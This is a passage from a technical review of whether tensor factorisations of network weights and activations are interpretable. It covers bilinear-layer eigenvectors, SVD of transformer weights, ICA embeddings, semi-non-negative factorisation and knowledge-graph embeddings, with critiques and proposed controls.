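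Hamreras and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that bond indices create latent spaces, put the idea to a test in the 2026 revision of their paper. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One of its layers was a tensor train with two cores, joined by a bond index with 32 values. For each image, every bond value comes with a whole array of numbers, because the other modes are still present. They averaged over those modes, which left 32 numbers per image, one for each "bond feature". (A feature that is 2 in one place and −2 in another averages to zero, so this step can hide information.)

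They then scored each feature by its purity. They took the 100 images with the highest values of the feature and the 100 with the lowest, found the share of the most common digit in each group, and kept the larger share. Mean purity was 0.83 over five random seeds, whereas images picked at random would score about 0.16. Purity had no clear relation to the bond dimension.

Bond features therefore carry information about digits, but a control experiment suggests that the tensor train contributes little to this. Hamreras and colleagues replaced the layer with two ordinary linear layers, the first mapping 128 inputs to 32 units and the second mapping those units to 16 outputs. Test accuracy stayed at about 98 per cent, and the 32 units had a mean purity of 0.93, higher than that of the bond features.

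If the tensor-train layer also maps 128 inputs to 16 outputs, its bond dimension doesn't restrict it. Both sizes are powers of two, so any split between two cores leaves one core with at most 32 combinations of input and output. A bond dimension of 32 is therefore enough to represent any 128 × 16 matrix, and the experiment can't show how low rank affects the features.

In the revision, Hamreras and colleagues also counted how many digits each feature responds to. They averaged each feature over the images of each digit and standardised the ten averages to have mean zero and standard deviation one. They called a feature selective for a digit if that digit's average was further from zero than a threshold. At a threshold of 1, nearly 99 per cent of the features were selective for several digits. Among the features still selective for at least one digit, about half were selective for only one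 at a threshold of 1.5, and all were at a threshold of 2. They conclude that most features are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, but that a few become specific at extreme values.

Standardising produces much of this pattern by itself, since two of ten standardised numbers can't both be greater than 2. For comparison, the last column of the table gives roughly the count expected from ten independent normal draws, standardised in the same way.

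| Threshold | Digits per selective feature, tensor train | Digits per selective feature, ordinary layers | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.49 | 6.49 | 6.5 |
| 1.25 | 2.24 | 2.31 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.0 |

At a threshold of 2, the trained networks had between 8 and 17 selective features out of 32. Random numbers would give about 11, so these counts can't distinguish a bond feature from noise. The purity scores are much better evidence.

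Hamreras and colleagues report that the digits 0, 1, 2 and 8 often share features, and suggest that the digits may have curves or strokes in common. However, a feature counts as selective for a digit whether the digit's average is unusually high or unusually low, so a feature shared by 0 and 1 could be high for one and low for the other.

The 2025 version listed greater interpretability as an advantage of tensorised networks and predicted that bond spaces would develop task-relevant representations. The revision no longer claims that bond spaces are more class-selective than ordinary layers. Its case now rests on the number of intermediate spaces that a tensor train exposes and the many equivalent ways of rearranging them. These rearrangements are a drawback for someone looking for latent variables, because each one gives different features. Singh and Orús work for Multiverse Computing, which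 sells tensor-network compression, so the control experiment went against their commercial interest.

### Eigenvectors of bilinear layers

The most thorough inspection of signed factors comes from Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. They start from the three-index tensor $B$ of a bilinear layer and choose an output direction $u$, such as the direction that raises the score for the digit 5. Weighting the output slices of $B$ by the entries of $u$ and adding them gives one matrix. Averaging this matrix with its transpose gives a symmetric matrix $Q$, which has an eigendecomposition:

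$$u \cdot y = x^{\top} Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2, \qquad Q = \sum_i \lambda_i\, v_i v_i^{\top}$$

The eigenvectors $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another and can have entries of either sign. Each contributes a separate term to the output, and the sign of its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ determines whether that term raises or lowers the score. The decomposition is exact if it includes all the terms.

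Pearce and colleagues translated the eigenvectors from image classifiers back into pixels. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. The two strongest positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 match its horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two match its lower part. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret, but they generally match strokes that a 5 shouldn't have, such as an upward curve at the top right. For pictures of clothing, the top eigenvectors match edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

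The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 depending on network size. Keeping only a handful per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. But how the eigenvectors look depends on how one trains the network. Without noise added to the training images, they concentrated on stray pixels near the edges, and more noise made them look more like digits. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), a forerunner of this work, also reports more interpretable features with noisy training and weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

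Pearce and colleagues tested the decomposition on a task where they knew the answer in advance. The network had to accept an image if it resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative, with black and white exchanged. The decomposition gave one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target. One eigenvector $v$ is enough because its contribution depends on the square of $v \cdot x$, which is similar for an image and its negative even though $v \cdot x$ changes sign.

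Language models are harder to inspect because their middle layers have no obvious output directions. Pearce and colleagues got output directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, they studied an output feature that is active at words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It responds when a negation feature and a feature that makes negative words more likely are both active, but barely responds when only one of them is.

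The matrix for this output has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Writing $n$ for the strength of negation and $s$ for the strength of negative sentiment, one can see where such a pair comes from:

$$ns = \tfrac{1}{4}(n+s)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(n-s)^2$$

One eigenvector corresponds to the sum of the negation feature $n$ and the sentiment feature $s$, and the other to their difference. Sentiment alone activates both eigenvectors equally, and their contributions cancel. Neither eigenvector represents negation or sentiment alone, whereas a single untied unit would have $n$ and $s$ as its factors. Pearce and colleagues could identify the two concepts because they already had the autoencoder's features for comparison. Together, the two eigenvectors predicted the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 at large values.

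Across three language models with up to 335 million parameters, one eigenvector per output feature gave an average correlation of about 0.65, which corresponds to 42 per cent of the variance. With two eigenvectors, most features had correlations above 0.75. These figures count only inputs on which the feature is active, since the correlations are generally lower on other inputs. They also depend on the autoencoder. In one layer, training the autoencoder for 16 times as long raised the mean correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. The language model's weights stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from different output directions.

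The method needs a bilinear model, but not necessarily one trained from scratch. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinear function from TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, while fine-tuning it on 400 million tokens. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

### What fixes the eigenvectors

For a given choice of $u$ and input coordinate system, the eigenvectors of $Q$ are perpendicular because $Q$ is symmetric, and each is unique except for its sign if no two eigenvalues are equal. Nearly equal eigenvalues cause the same instability as nearly equal core slices do in a Tucker decomposition.

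Requiring the eigenvectors to be perpendicular is a choice, because the same sum of squares can be written using directions that aren't perpendicular, and the network's output would be the same. Pearce and colleagues expect this constraint to limit interpretability when many eigenvalues are large, and they say an eigenvector isn't guaranteed to have a single meaning.

Whether two directions are perpendicular also depends on the coordinates. Suppose a layer computes $2x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + 2x_2^2$. Its matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the top eigenvector responds to $x_1 + x_2$. Now let the preceding linear layer supply $x_2/2$ instead of $x_2$, and adjust the weights so that the output stays the same. The matrix then has rows (2, 2) and (2, 8), and its top eigenvector responds to $x_1 + 1.65x_2$. The image classifiers have a linear embedding directly before the bilinear layer, so their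 hidden coordinates can be rescaled in the same way. Rotating the hidden coordinates doesn't change what the eigenvectors respond to, because the eigenvectors rotate with them. Weight decay discourages uneven scalings, which may be one reason why different runs agree so well.

The output direction also involves a convention. Adding the same function to the scores of all ten digits leaves a classifier's probabilities unchanged but changes the matrix and eigenvectors for every digit. For the task with two answers, Pearce and colleagues avoided this problem by decomposing the difference between the two scores.

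Flattening the two input modes of $B$ into one and taking a singular value decomposition gives output directions derived from the weights. On MNIST, the strongest of these directions separates digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, especially 5. Pearce and colleagues did not find the results more interpretable than the digit-by-digit ones. Each singular vector on the input side is still a matrix, which needs a further eigendecomposition before anyone can inspect it.

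### Stacks of bilinear layers

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to several layers. It stacked bilinear layers with no other nonlinear function between them and added a constant to the input, so that a three-layer network computes polynomials of degree up to eight. Such a network unfolds into a tree of tensors with eight copies of the input at its leaves.

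The spaces between layers have the usual freedom of basis, which Dooms and colleagues remove in three steps:

1. Starting from the input, they make each layer's tensor orthonormal and pass the remainder on to the next layer.
2. Starting from the output, they compute a matrix for each bond that measures how strongly its directions affect the whole tree. The eigenvectors of this matrix become the new basis.
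3. They discard the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

They applied this to a three-layer network that recognises photographed house numbers with 85.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ordinary network. About 70 per cent of its bond dimensions could be removed without reducing accuracy. The next table gives the effective number of dimensions at each bond, a measure that gives little weight to small singular values.

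| Bond | Singular value decomposition of individual layers | Decomposition of the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

None of the layers has low rank on its own. The simple structure appears only when one takes the layers above and below into account, so decomposing a single weight tensor of this network would not reveal it.

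In the new basis, interactions with the constant make up about 90 per cent of the norm of the first two layers, so these layers are almost linear. Dooms and colleagues used this to trace the top eigenvectors of the last layer back to the pixels, where they look like typical digits. Some first-layer directions resemble rough digits, and others detect edges.

The measure of importance treats the eight copies of the input as if they could be different images, but in use they are always the same image. A direction could therefore rank highly because of combinations of images that never occur. The bound on the truncation error also applies to the tensor, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss for future work.

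### Singular vectors of transformer weights

In 2022, before the work on bilinear layers, Beren Millidge and Sid Black tried to read the weights of an ordinary transformer directly. They took the singular value decompositions of weight matrices in GPT-2 medium, a language model with 24 layers. For attention, they used the product of each head's value and output matrices, which avoids the arbitrary coordinates inside a head. They compared each singular vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and listed the closest tokens.

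Many of the lists had clear themes. In one late-layer head, one direction gave words for recordings, another for newspapers and journals, and a third for social media. Some directions had opposites at their two ends, such as fire and ice. The first singular vector usually had no theme and listed only very common or very rare tokens. The method did not work on the products of query and key matrices.

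Millidge and Black also labelled about 960 directions of the feed-forward input weights by hand, counting a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its tokens fitted one theme. The share of interpretable directions rose with depth. To cover more directions, they used GPT-3 to propose themes and then check them. It tended to propose themes even for meaningless lists, and its answers depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. In the hand labels, directions with smaller singular values were less interpretable, but GPT-3's labels did not reproduce this pattern.

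Readers raised several objections. Singular vectors with nearly equal singular values are unstable, although Millidge and Black replied that the values in their example were reasonably well separated. A matrix can't have more singular vectors than its rank, so the method would miss features if a model packs more features into a space than the space has dimensions. Another reader noted that a singular value decomposition of simple word counts also produces lists with themes, so themes alone may reflect little more than which words occur together.

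Davis Brown, who had studied singular vectors in image networks, reported that the top direction was less interpretable there too. In one network it tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture common to many classes. Other directions were sometimes more interpretable than individual neurons. The size of a singular value is therefore a poor guide to how interpretable its vector is.

The documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, a tool based on this method, warns that numerical instability makes the vectors inconsistent across devices. It also says that the library's default settings don't replicate the original results. A likely reason is that the library rescales and centres the weights when it loads a model, which leaves the predictions unchanged but can alter the singular vectors.

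Later work has tested singular vectors with better controls. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared the singular values of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with those expected of random matrices, and found deviations among both the smallest and the largest values. The paper's later version reports that, where these deviations occurred, the singular vectors overlapped considerably with the main directions of variation in the model's activations. This is evidence that training left traces of the data in particular singular vectors. A researcher who looks only at the largest singular values may therefore miss some of what the model learned.

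*Beyond Components* splits attention heads and feed-forward layers into singular directions and checks them on standard tasks, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* describes the rank-one pieces that SVD produces from feed-forward weights as a natural decomposition. It is natural in that SVD needs no training, but SVD makes the pieces perpendicular for any weight matrix.

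### Weaknesses of inspection

Dooms and colleagues complain that much interpretability research cherry-picks its examples, and there is some cherry-picking in the studies of signed factors too. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the negation example, though they also show a random sample of nine features. Dooms and colleagues show the six most important directions of each layer and the further eigenvectors of three digits. Millidge and Black's hand labels are less selective because they cover every direction in a fixed range.

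Even an accurate ranking of features by importance can mislead someone who looks only at the strongest one. In one of Dooms and colleagues' examples, an image of a 3 looks somewhat like a 9, and the largest positive contribution comes from a feature for 9. The network still correctly answers 3 because many small negative contributions lower the score for 9.

A name given to a factor after looking at a list is weak evidence, because people and language models are good at finding themes. A stricter procedure would fix the name, use it to predict the factor's values on new inputs, and measure how accurate the predictions are.

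None of these studies reports the most important control, a comparison with a random basis. Millidge and Black found no themes in random matrices, which shows that the trained weights matter, but not that the singular vectors are the right directions within those weights. To test this, one could take the top 20 singular vectors, rotate them at random among themselves, mix the rotated directions with the originals, and have raters label them all without knowing which are which. If the rotated directions were just as interpretable, the meaning would belong to the subspace rather than to the individual vectors. The same test would work for the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer and for bond features.

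Rotated directions could well look interpretable, because people usually judge a factor by the inputs that activate it most. Suppose that texts about sport and texts about cookery are equally common, that no text is about both, and that the strength of each topic in texts about it follows an exponential distribution with mean one. If a direction responds to sport with weight 0.8 and to cookery with weight 0.6, 92 per cent of the texts that score above 6 are about sport, and a researcher would probably name the direction after sport. But only 60 per cent of the texts that score above 1 are about sport. The purity measure for bond features uses only the two extremes, and the correlations for bilinear language models leave out inputs on which the output feature is inactive, so neither would reliably reveal such a mixture.

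*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses an automated pipeline of language models to test explanations of individual weights on the full training distribution, because a component can have different functions on different subsets of inputs. Most weights in the networks it studies are zero, which makes each remaining weight easier to explain than a factor of a dense tensor.

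## Comparisons of signed and constrained factors

Testing whether non-negative factors are easier to read than signed ones requires changing only the constraint. None of the inspection studies did this. A few other studies come closer, but they mostly factorise word counts, word embeddings or activations rather than a transformer's weights.

### Non-negative sparse word embeddings

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, factorised co-occurrence data, which record how often each word appears in which contexts. They wrote each word's co-occurrence vector as a combination of learned directions and used the coefficients as the word's embedding. The coefficients had to be non-negative, and a penalty on their sum pushed most of them to zero. The directions could have entries of either sign, so the non-negativity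 constraint applied to only one of the two factors.

A word-intrusion task tested whether people could interpret the coordinates. Each person saw a coordinate's highest-scoring words mixed with one low-scoring word, and had to pick the odd one out. The word "parliament" is easy to spot among kitchen utensils, but if the top words have nothing in common, the person can only guess. People found the odd word more often with these coordinates than with those of a singular value decomposition.

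We can't tell from the comparison which constraint helped, because the two methods differ in sparsity and orthogonality as well as in sign. Singular vectors are signed and orthogonal, and they rarely contain zeros.

### Signed embeddings in a fixed rotation

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, changed only the rotation. They trained 300-dimensional word embeddings with skip-gram, a small network that predicts a word's neighbours. Its embedding table is a trained weight matrix, so they were factorising weights, though not a transformer's. They whitened the table, making its columns uncorrelated with variance one, then used ICA to find the rotation that makes the columns as independent as possible. The entries can be positive or negative.

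Many of the resulting axes have a clear theme. The words "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" have high values on one axis. The word "ferrari" has high values on two, one for cars and one for Italian things.

They compared ICA with three other ways of choosing axes. PCA orders the axes by variance, ZCA stays as close as possible to the original coordinates, and varimax is an older rotation method from factor analysis that favours a few large entries. They ran the word-intrusion test without human judges, scoring each axis by the ratio of the intruder's distance from the axis's top five words to the distance between those words. A score of 1 means the intruder is no further from the top words than they are from one another.

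| Axes | Word-intrusion score |
|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.04 |
| PCA | 1.13 |
| Varimax | 1.26 |
| ICA | 1.57 |

Rotating the axes doesn't change the distance between any two words, so the scores differ because each set of axes puts different words at the top. Suppose the food words are at (3, 0), the car words at (0, 3) and all other words near zero. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, both groups are at 2.12 on one axis, and its top five words mix food and car words. On the other axis, the food words are at −2.12 and the car words at 2.12.

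In this example, several criteria select the same axes. Only the original axes (and those that swap the two groups) make every entry non-negative. They also have the most zeros, and ICA selects them because a column with many values near zero and a few large ones is far from Gaussian. Comparing non-negative and rotated factors is informative only if the criteria select different axes. This would happen if an axis had "hot" at one end and "cold" at the other, because a non-negative method would then need two coordinates where ICA could use one.

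The real embeddings resemble the example in being strongly non-Gaussian along the ICA axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues, who found this, describe the cloud of word vectors as spiky. These embeddings therefore lack the even spread over directions that Arora and colleagues' model assumes.

ICA also addresses the gauge freedom of the embedding table. Skip-gram's predictions depend only on dot products between word vectors and a separate set of context vectors, so one can multiply the word vectors by any invertible matrix and adjust the context vectors to keep the predictions the same. To test what such a change does to the axes, Yamagiwa and colleagues took embeddings trained separately for different languages, distorted each set with its own random rotation and scaling, and tried to translate English words into five other languages. The table shows the percentage of words whose top translation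 was correct.

| Method | Original embeddings | After random distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares map fitted to known translations | 84.7 | 55.3 |
| Rotation fitted to known translations | 85.0 | 18.7 |
| ICA in each language separately | 19.5 | 18.6 |
| PCA in each language separately | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The distortion hardly affects ICA, as one would expect, because whitening removes the scaling and ICA then finds the rotation afresh. The axes therefore belong to the embeddings and not to the coordinates that training happened to use. They also correspond across languages far better than the PCA axes do. But an accuracy of 19 per cent is a long way from 85 per cent, so many axes match only loosely. (One also needs some known translations to work out which axis in one language corresponds to which in another.)

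ICA can't find more axes than the embedding's 300 dimensions, so it would miss some concepts if there were more than 300. It also returns the most independent axes it can find, even if they aren't independent.

If we read the axes as continuous latent variables, we also have to specify what they vary over. In the skip-gram table, each row is a word and counts once, however common the word is. An ICA axis thus describes variation across the vocabulary, and two axes that are independent across the vocabulary may still be strongly related in running text. Yamagiwa and colleagues also applied ICA to the language model BERT's activations for 100,000 tokens of text and found axes that matched those of ordinary word embeddings well. Those axes are latent directions in activations, not factors of BERT's weights.

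### Non-negative coefficients for activations

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that classical non-negative matrix factorisation doesn't suit language model activations because they can be negative, and that preprocessing them to remove the signs may distort their structure. Most work on language models therefore uses semi-non-negative factorisation, which constrains the coefficients to be non-negative but not the features. Similarly, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) writes each token's activation vector between a transformer's layers as a sum of a few dictionary vectors with non-negative weights.

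Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied the method inside the feed-forward layers (MLPs) of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. They recorded the activations of a layer's hidden neurons on $n$ tokens and put them in a matrix $A$ with a row per neuron and a column per token. Then they fitted

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \geq 0$$

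Each column of $Z$ is a feature, a combination of neurons with positive or negative weights. The matching row of $Y$ records how much of the feature each token contains, so a researcher can look up directly which tokens a feature came from. Multiplying a column of $Z$ by the layer's output weights gives the direction that the feature adds to the layer's output.

The algorithm starts from random matrices and repeats these steps:

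1. With $Y$ fixed, it computes the best $Z$ by least squares.
2. It keeps only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in each column of $Z$, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero.
3. With $Z$ fixed, it multiplies every entry of $Y$ by a non-negative number that reduces the error. This can shrink an entry to zero but never make it negative.

For a single feature $z$ and a single token with activations $a$, the multiplier for the coefficient $y$ is $\sqrt{(z \cdot a)/(y\, z \cdot z)}$ if $z \cdot a$ is positive and zero otherwise. If $z = (1, -2)$ and $a = (2, -3)$, then $z \cdot a = 8$ and $z \cdot z = 5$. Starting from 1, $y$ goes to 1.26, then 1.42, and converges to the least-squares answer, 8/5 = 1.6. If the token instead has the opposite activations, $(-2, 3)$, the coefficient becomes zero. An unconstrained method would use −1.6, but this method needs a separate feature to represent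 the opposite pattern.

### Detection and steering results

To test whether features respond to concepts, Shafran and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from the inputs that activated it most. The model then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio between the feature's average similarity to the fitting sentences and its average similarity to the neutral ones. This test is close to the stricter procedure of naming a factor and then using the name to predict its values on new inputs.

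More than 75 per cent of the features had positive scores in most of the layers tested. A random direction should score near zero and be positive about half the time, so the size of the scores is more informative than the share that are positive. Average scores in Llama ranged from 2.99 in the lowest layer to 0.48 in the highest. If the scores use natural logarithms, these averages correspond to ratios of about 20 and 1.6.

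Shafran and colleagues compared the features with large public sparse autoencoders and with small autoencoders trained on the same data with the same number of features. The factorisation did about as well as or better than the public autoencoders and beat the small ones. However, the training set was only 200 generated sentences about 20 chosen concepts. The small autoencoders were hard to train on so little data, and the team trained 252 of them to find usable settings.

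In the steering test, a feature was amplified while the model continued the phrase "I think that", and a language model graded each continuation from 0 to 2 on fluency and on how well it expressed the concept. The features beat the autoencoders in every layer and often matched or exceeded a supervised baseline, which takes the difference between the average activations on sentences with and without the concept. Absolute scores were low, with average combined scores for concept and fluency between 0.10 and 0.45 in Llama.

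In the later layers, the descriptions used for steering came from the tokens that each feature most promotes or suppresses, so the test partly checks whether a feature that raises the scores of certain words makes the model use those words. All the methods were tested this way, so the ranking is still informative. Every feature was also tried with both signs and the best result kept, because some features suppress a concept instead of promoting it. The constraint makes each feature's coefficients non-negative, but it doesn't guarantee that adding the feature promotes its concept.

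Their analysis of weekdays gives some reason to keep signs in $Z$. In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days share a core set of neurons, and amplifying that core raised the scores of all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found in only one day's feature raised that day's score and mostly lowered the others. For example, amplifying the neurons specific to Friday raised "Friday" by 1.3 and lowered each of the other days by 1.6 to 2.9.

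### What the one-sided constraint contributes

Non-negativity may not explain these results. Shafran and colleagues chose the method because earlier work on images had found that non-negative factorisation splits faces into recognisable parts, and they expect the semi-non-negative version to keep this benefit. But the argument that non-negativity produces parts depends on nothing cancelling, and signed features can still cancel. For example, the features (5, 1) and (−5, 1), each with a coefficient of 1, add up to (0, 2), so the large entries disappear.

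The constraint on $Y$ is also much weaker than it looks, because any signed factorisation can be turned into a semi-non-negative one with a single extra feature. One adds a constant $c_r$ to every coefficient of feature $r$, large enough to make them all non-negative, and subtracts the same amount through the new feature:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{k} z_r\, y_r \;=\; \sum_{r=1}^{k} z_r\,(y_r + c_r) \;+\; \Big(-\sum_{r=1}^{k} c_r z_r\Big)\cdot 1$$

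For example, suppose three tokens have the coefficients 2, −1 and −3 on a single feature $z$. Adding 3 to each gives 5, 2 and 0, and a new feature $-3z$, with a coefficient of 1 for every token, offsets the change. So the singular vectors of an activation matrix satisfy the same sign constraint with one added feature, even though they would score poorly on a test like Murphy and colleagues'. Full non-negativity, which also constrains the features, can instead raise the number of components without limit.

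Nor does the constraint determine the features. With two or more of them, any positive number $t$ gives another exact solution:

$$z_1 y_1 + z_2 y_2 = z_1\,(y_1 + t\,y_2) + (z_2 - t\,z_1)\,y_2$$

The new coefficients are still non-negative. Ordinary non-negative factorisation limits $t$, because $z_2 - t z_1$ gets a negative entry once $t$ is large enough. Here the features can have negative entries, so $t$ has no limit, and non-negative coefficients alone never make the features unique.

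The rule that keeps 1 per cent of the entries narrows down these solutions more than the sign constraint does. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ use different neurons, $z_2 - t z_1$ uses the neurons of both, so the limit on nonzero entries disfavors it. The sign constraint gives each feature a direction. Zero means that the feature is absent, the feature can't represent one concept with positive values and an unrelated one with negative values, and the list of its strongest tokens describes everything it was fitted to.

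Shafran and colleagues report runs with different sparsity levels. The table averages their scores for Llama over the layers they give.

| Entries kept in each feature | Concept detection | Steering and fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.70 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 1.61 | 0.22 |

They call 1 per cent the best setting, but the differences are small compared with the spread between features, and in four of the six layers the detection score was higher at 10 per cent than at 1. All of these settings are sparse, so the runs don't show what would happen with no limit. Three ways of initialising the algorithm also gave similar average scores, but the algebra above gives us reason to doubt that the features would be the same.

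Shafran and colleagues never varied the sign constraint, even in their comparison with sparse autoencoders, which also combine signed directions with non-negative coefficients. They left out PCA and ICA, the natural signed competitors, because earlier studies had found that these methods do worse than sparse autoencoders in causal tests. That finding counts somewhat against ICA for language models, although autoencoders differ from ICA in sign and also have many more features than dimensions.

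### The price of a probabilistic reading

All the factors so far fall short of what Tarasov and colleagues require, since at least one factor is signed. Loconte, Di Mauro and colleagues (2023), in *How to Turn Your Knowledge Graph Embeddings into Generative Models*, measured what it costs to meet the requirement in full. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts in the form of triples, such as (loxoprofen, interacts, COX2), which says that a drug interacts with a protein. The triples form a tensor with modes for subject, predicate and object. A standard model gives every triple a score in CP form,

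$$\phi(s,r,o) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} e_{si}\, w_{ri}\, e'_{oi}$$

where $e_s$, $w_r$ and $e'_o$ are embeddings learned from the known facts. These embeddings are the model's weights and at the same time the CP factors of the table of scores, so nobody has to decompose anything after training.

In the usual model the entries are signed, and the probability of a triple is proportional to $\exp \phi$, so the components multiply, as they do in a language model's output scores. The normalising constant is a sum over every possible triple, about $10^{11}$ for a small benchmark graph. Loconte and colleagues made the probability proportional either to $\phi$, with non-negative embeddings, or to $\phi^2$, with signed ones. Both choices make the sum fast to compute. For the non-negative model, one adds up the embeddings of all subjects, all predicates and all objects separately, then puts the three totals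 into the CP formula.

They then tested how well each version fills in a missing subject or object. They scored this by mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking, so a perfect score is 1. They also tested ComplEx, a related model with complex-valued embeddings. All the models in this table were trained with the same kind of objective.

| Model | FB15k-237 (general facts) | WN18RR (word relations) | ogbl-biokg (biomedicine) |
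|---|---|---|---|
| CP, original | 0.310 | 0.105 | 0.831 |
| CP, non-negative | 0.237 | 0.027 | 0.496 |
| CP, squared | 0.315 | 0.104 | 0.848 |
| ComplEx, original | 0.342 | 0.471 | 0.829 |
| ComplEx, non-negative | 0.214 | 0.030 | 0.503 |
| ComplEx, squared | 0.334 | 0.420 | 0.858 |

Non-negativity lowers CP's score by 24, 74 and 40 per cent on the three graphs. Squaring hardly lowers the score, and on two of the graphs the squared CP model does slightly better than the original. The loss therefore comes from the sign constraint, not from requiring the outputs to be probabilities.

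Loconte and colleagues conclude that negative embedding values are crucial, but the squared model can also express more with the same number of parameters, because multiplying out $\phi^2$ gives $d^2$ products instead of $d$. Testing a squared model with non-negative embeddings would show how much of the gain comes from the signs and how much from the squaring.

Of the versions in the table, only non-negative CP is a naive Bayes model, whose components can be read as the values of a discrete latent variable. Loconte and colleagues note that negative parameters prevent this interpretation in the squared models. Negative parameters also prevent it in non-negative ComplEx, whose formula contains a subtraction even though its outputs are never negative. The squared models and non-negative ComplEx can generate triples without a hidden variable by drawing the subject, then the predicate, then the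 object.

Non-negative CP mostly generates less realistic triples than squared CP. When trained by maximum likelihood, the non-negative model scored 0.433 and the squared model 0.070 for distance from real test triples (lower is better) on the general graph, and 0.738 and 0.017 on the biomedical graph. On the graph of word relations, the non-negative model scored better, at 0.578 compared with 0.768. All the models performed poorly on that graph because its test facts are distributed differently from its training facts.

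Their main experiments measure accuracy, calibration and the quality of generated triples. They show how much performance these models lost under the non-negativity constraint, but they don't examine whether the components that the constraint made into latent classes group entities that a person would recognise as belonging together.

### Non-negativity, sparsity or rotation

The best evidence that signed factors can be readable comes from ICA. Its axes had a word-intrusion score of 1.57, compared with 1.13 for PCA, although the two sets of axes contain the same information and neither has a sign constraint. At least by this automatic measure, choosing the right rotation was enough, which makes it hard to argue that non-negativity is necessary for readable factors.

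The right rotation probably depends a lot on sparsity. Varimax, which selects axes on which a few entries are large, came second. ICA selects non-Gaussian axes, and on the axes it selected for these embeddings, each word has only a few large coordinates. When Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only each word's largest coordinates and set the rest to zero, ICA retained the most performance on analogy and word-similarity tasks. In the bilinear networks of Nema and colleagues, too, the penalty that separated the planted interactions favoured zeros rather than positive weights.

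Non-negativity might still help in combination with sparsity. It prevents a feature from representing one thing with positive values and something unrelated with negative values. It also tends to produce zeros, because components can't cancel each other's excess. Every non-negative method above was also sparse, so the comparisons can't separate the effects of non-negativity from those of sparsity.

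A brief search of arXiv found no study that imposes non-negativity on the factors of a transformer's weights and then tests what those factors mean. The closest match, *Uncovering Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (2023), factorises the Fisher information for individual examples instead of the weights. Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights.

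Such a study would be feasible. One could put the positive and negative parts of a weight matrix into separate slices of a tensor, which then has no negative entries, and fit non-negative and signed CP decompositions with and without a sparsity penalty. Raters who don't know which decomposition each component came from could then label the components. The number of components would need to be chosen carefully, because splitting the signs can turn one signed component into several non-negative ones. If $u$ and $v$ each contain both positive and negative entries, the signed component $uv^{\top}$ becomes four non-negative components, one for each combination of signs. Raters would then see four components even if the network uses $uv^{\top}$ as one unit.

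## Interventions on individual components

A researcher can test whether a network uses $uv^{\top}$ as a unit of computation, which raters can't tell, by deleting it from the weights and measuring how the output changes. This test doesn't require a probability model, and the signs and scale of the factors don't matter. It does matter where the components come from. Some researchers build layers out of tensor factors and train them so that their parts specialise. Others split up the weights of a network that is already trained.

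### Experts as slices of a tensor

A mixture of experts is a layer with many alternative weight matrices, called experts, and a gate that sets how much of each to use on a given input. Stacking the matrices gives a tensor with modes for expert, input and output. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2024) keeps this tensor in factorised form throughout. For an input $z$, the layer computes

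$$y_o = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} a_n\, z_i\, W_{nio}, \qquad a = \mathrm{entmax}(G^{\top} z)$$

where $G$ holds the gate's weights. The entmax function turns the gate's scores into non-negative coefficients that sum to one, and it can set many of them to exactly zero. In the CP version, $W_{nio} = \sum_r p_{nr}\, q_{ir}\, s_{or}$, so the output becomes

$$y_o = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \Big(\sum_n a_n p_{nr}\Big)\Big(\sum_i z_i q_{ir}\Big)\, s_{or}$$

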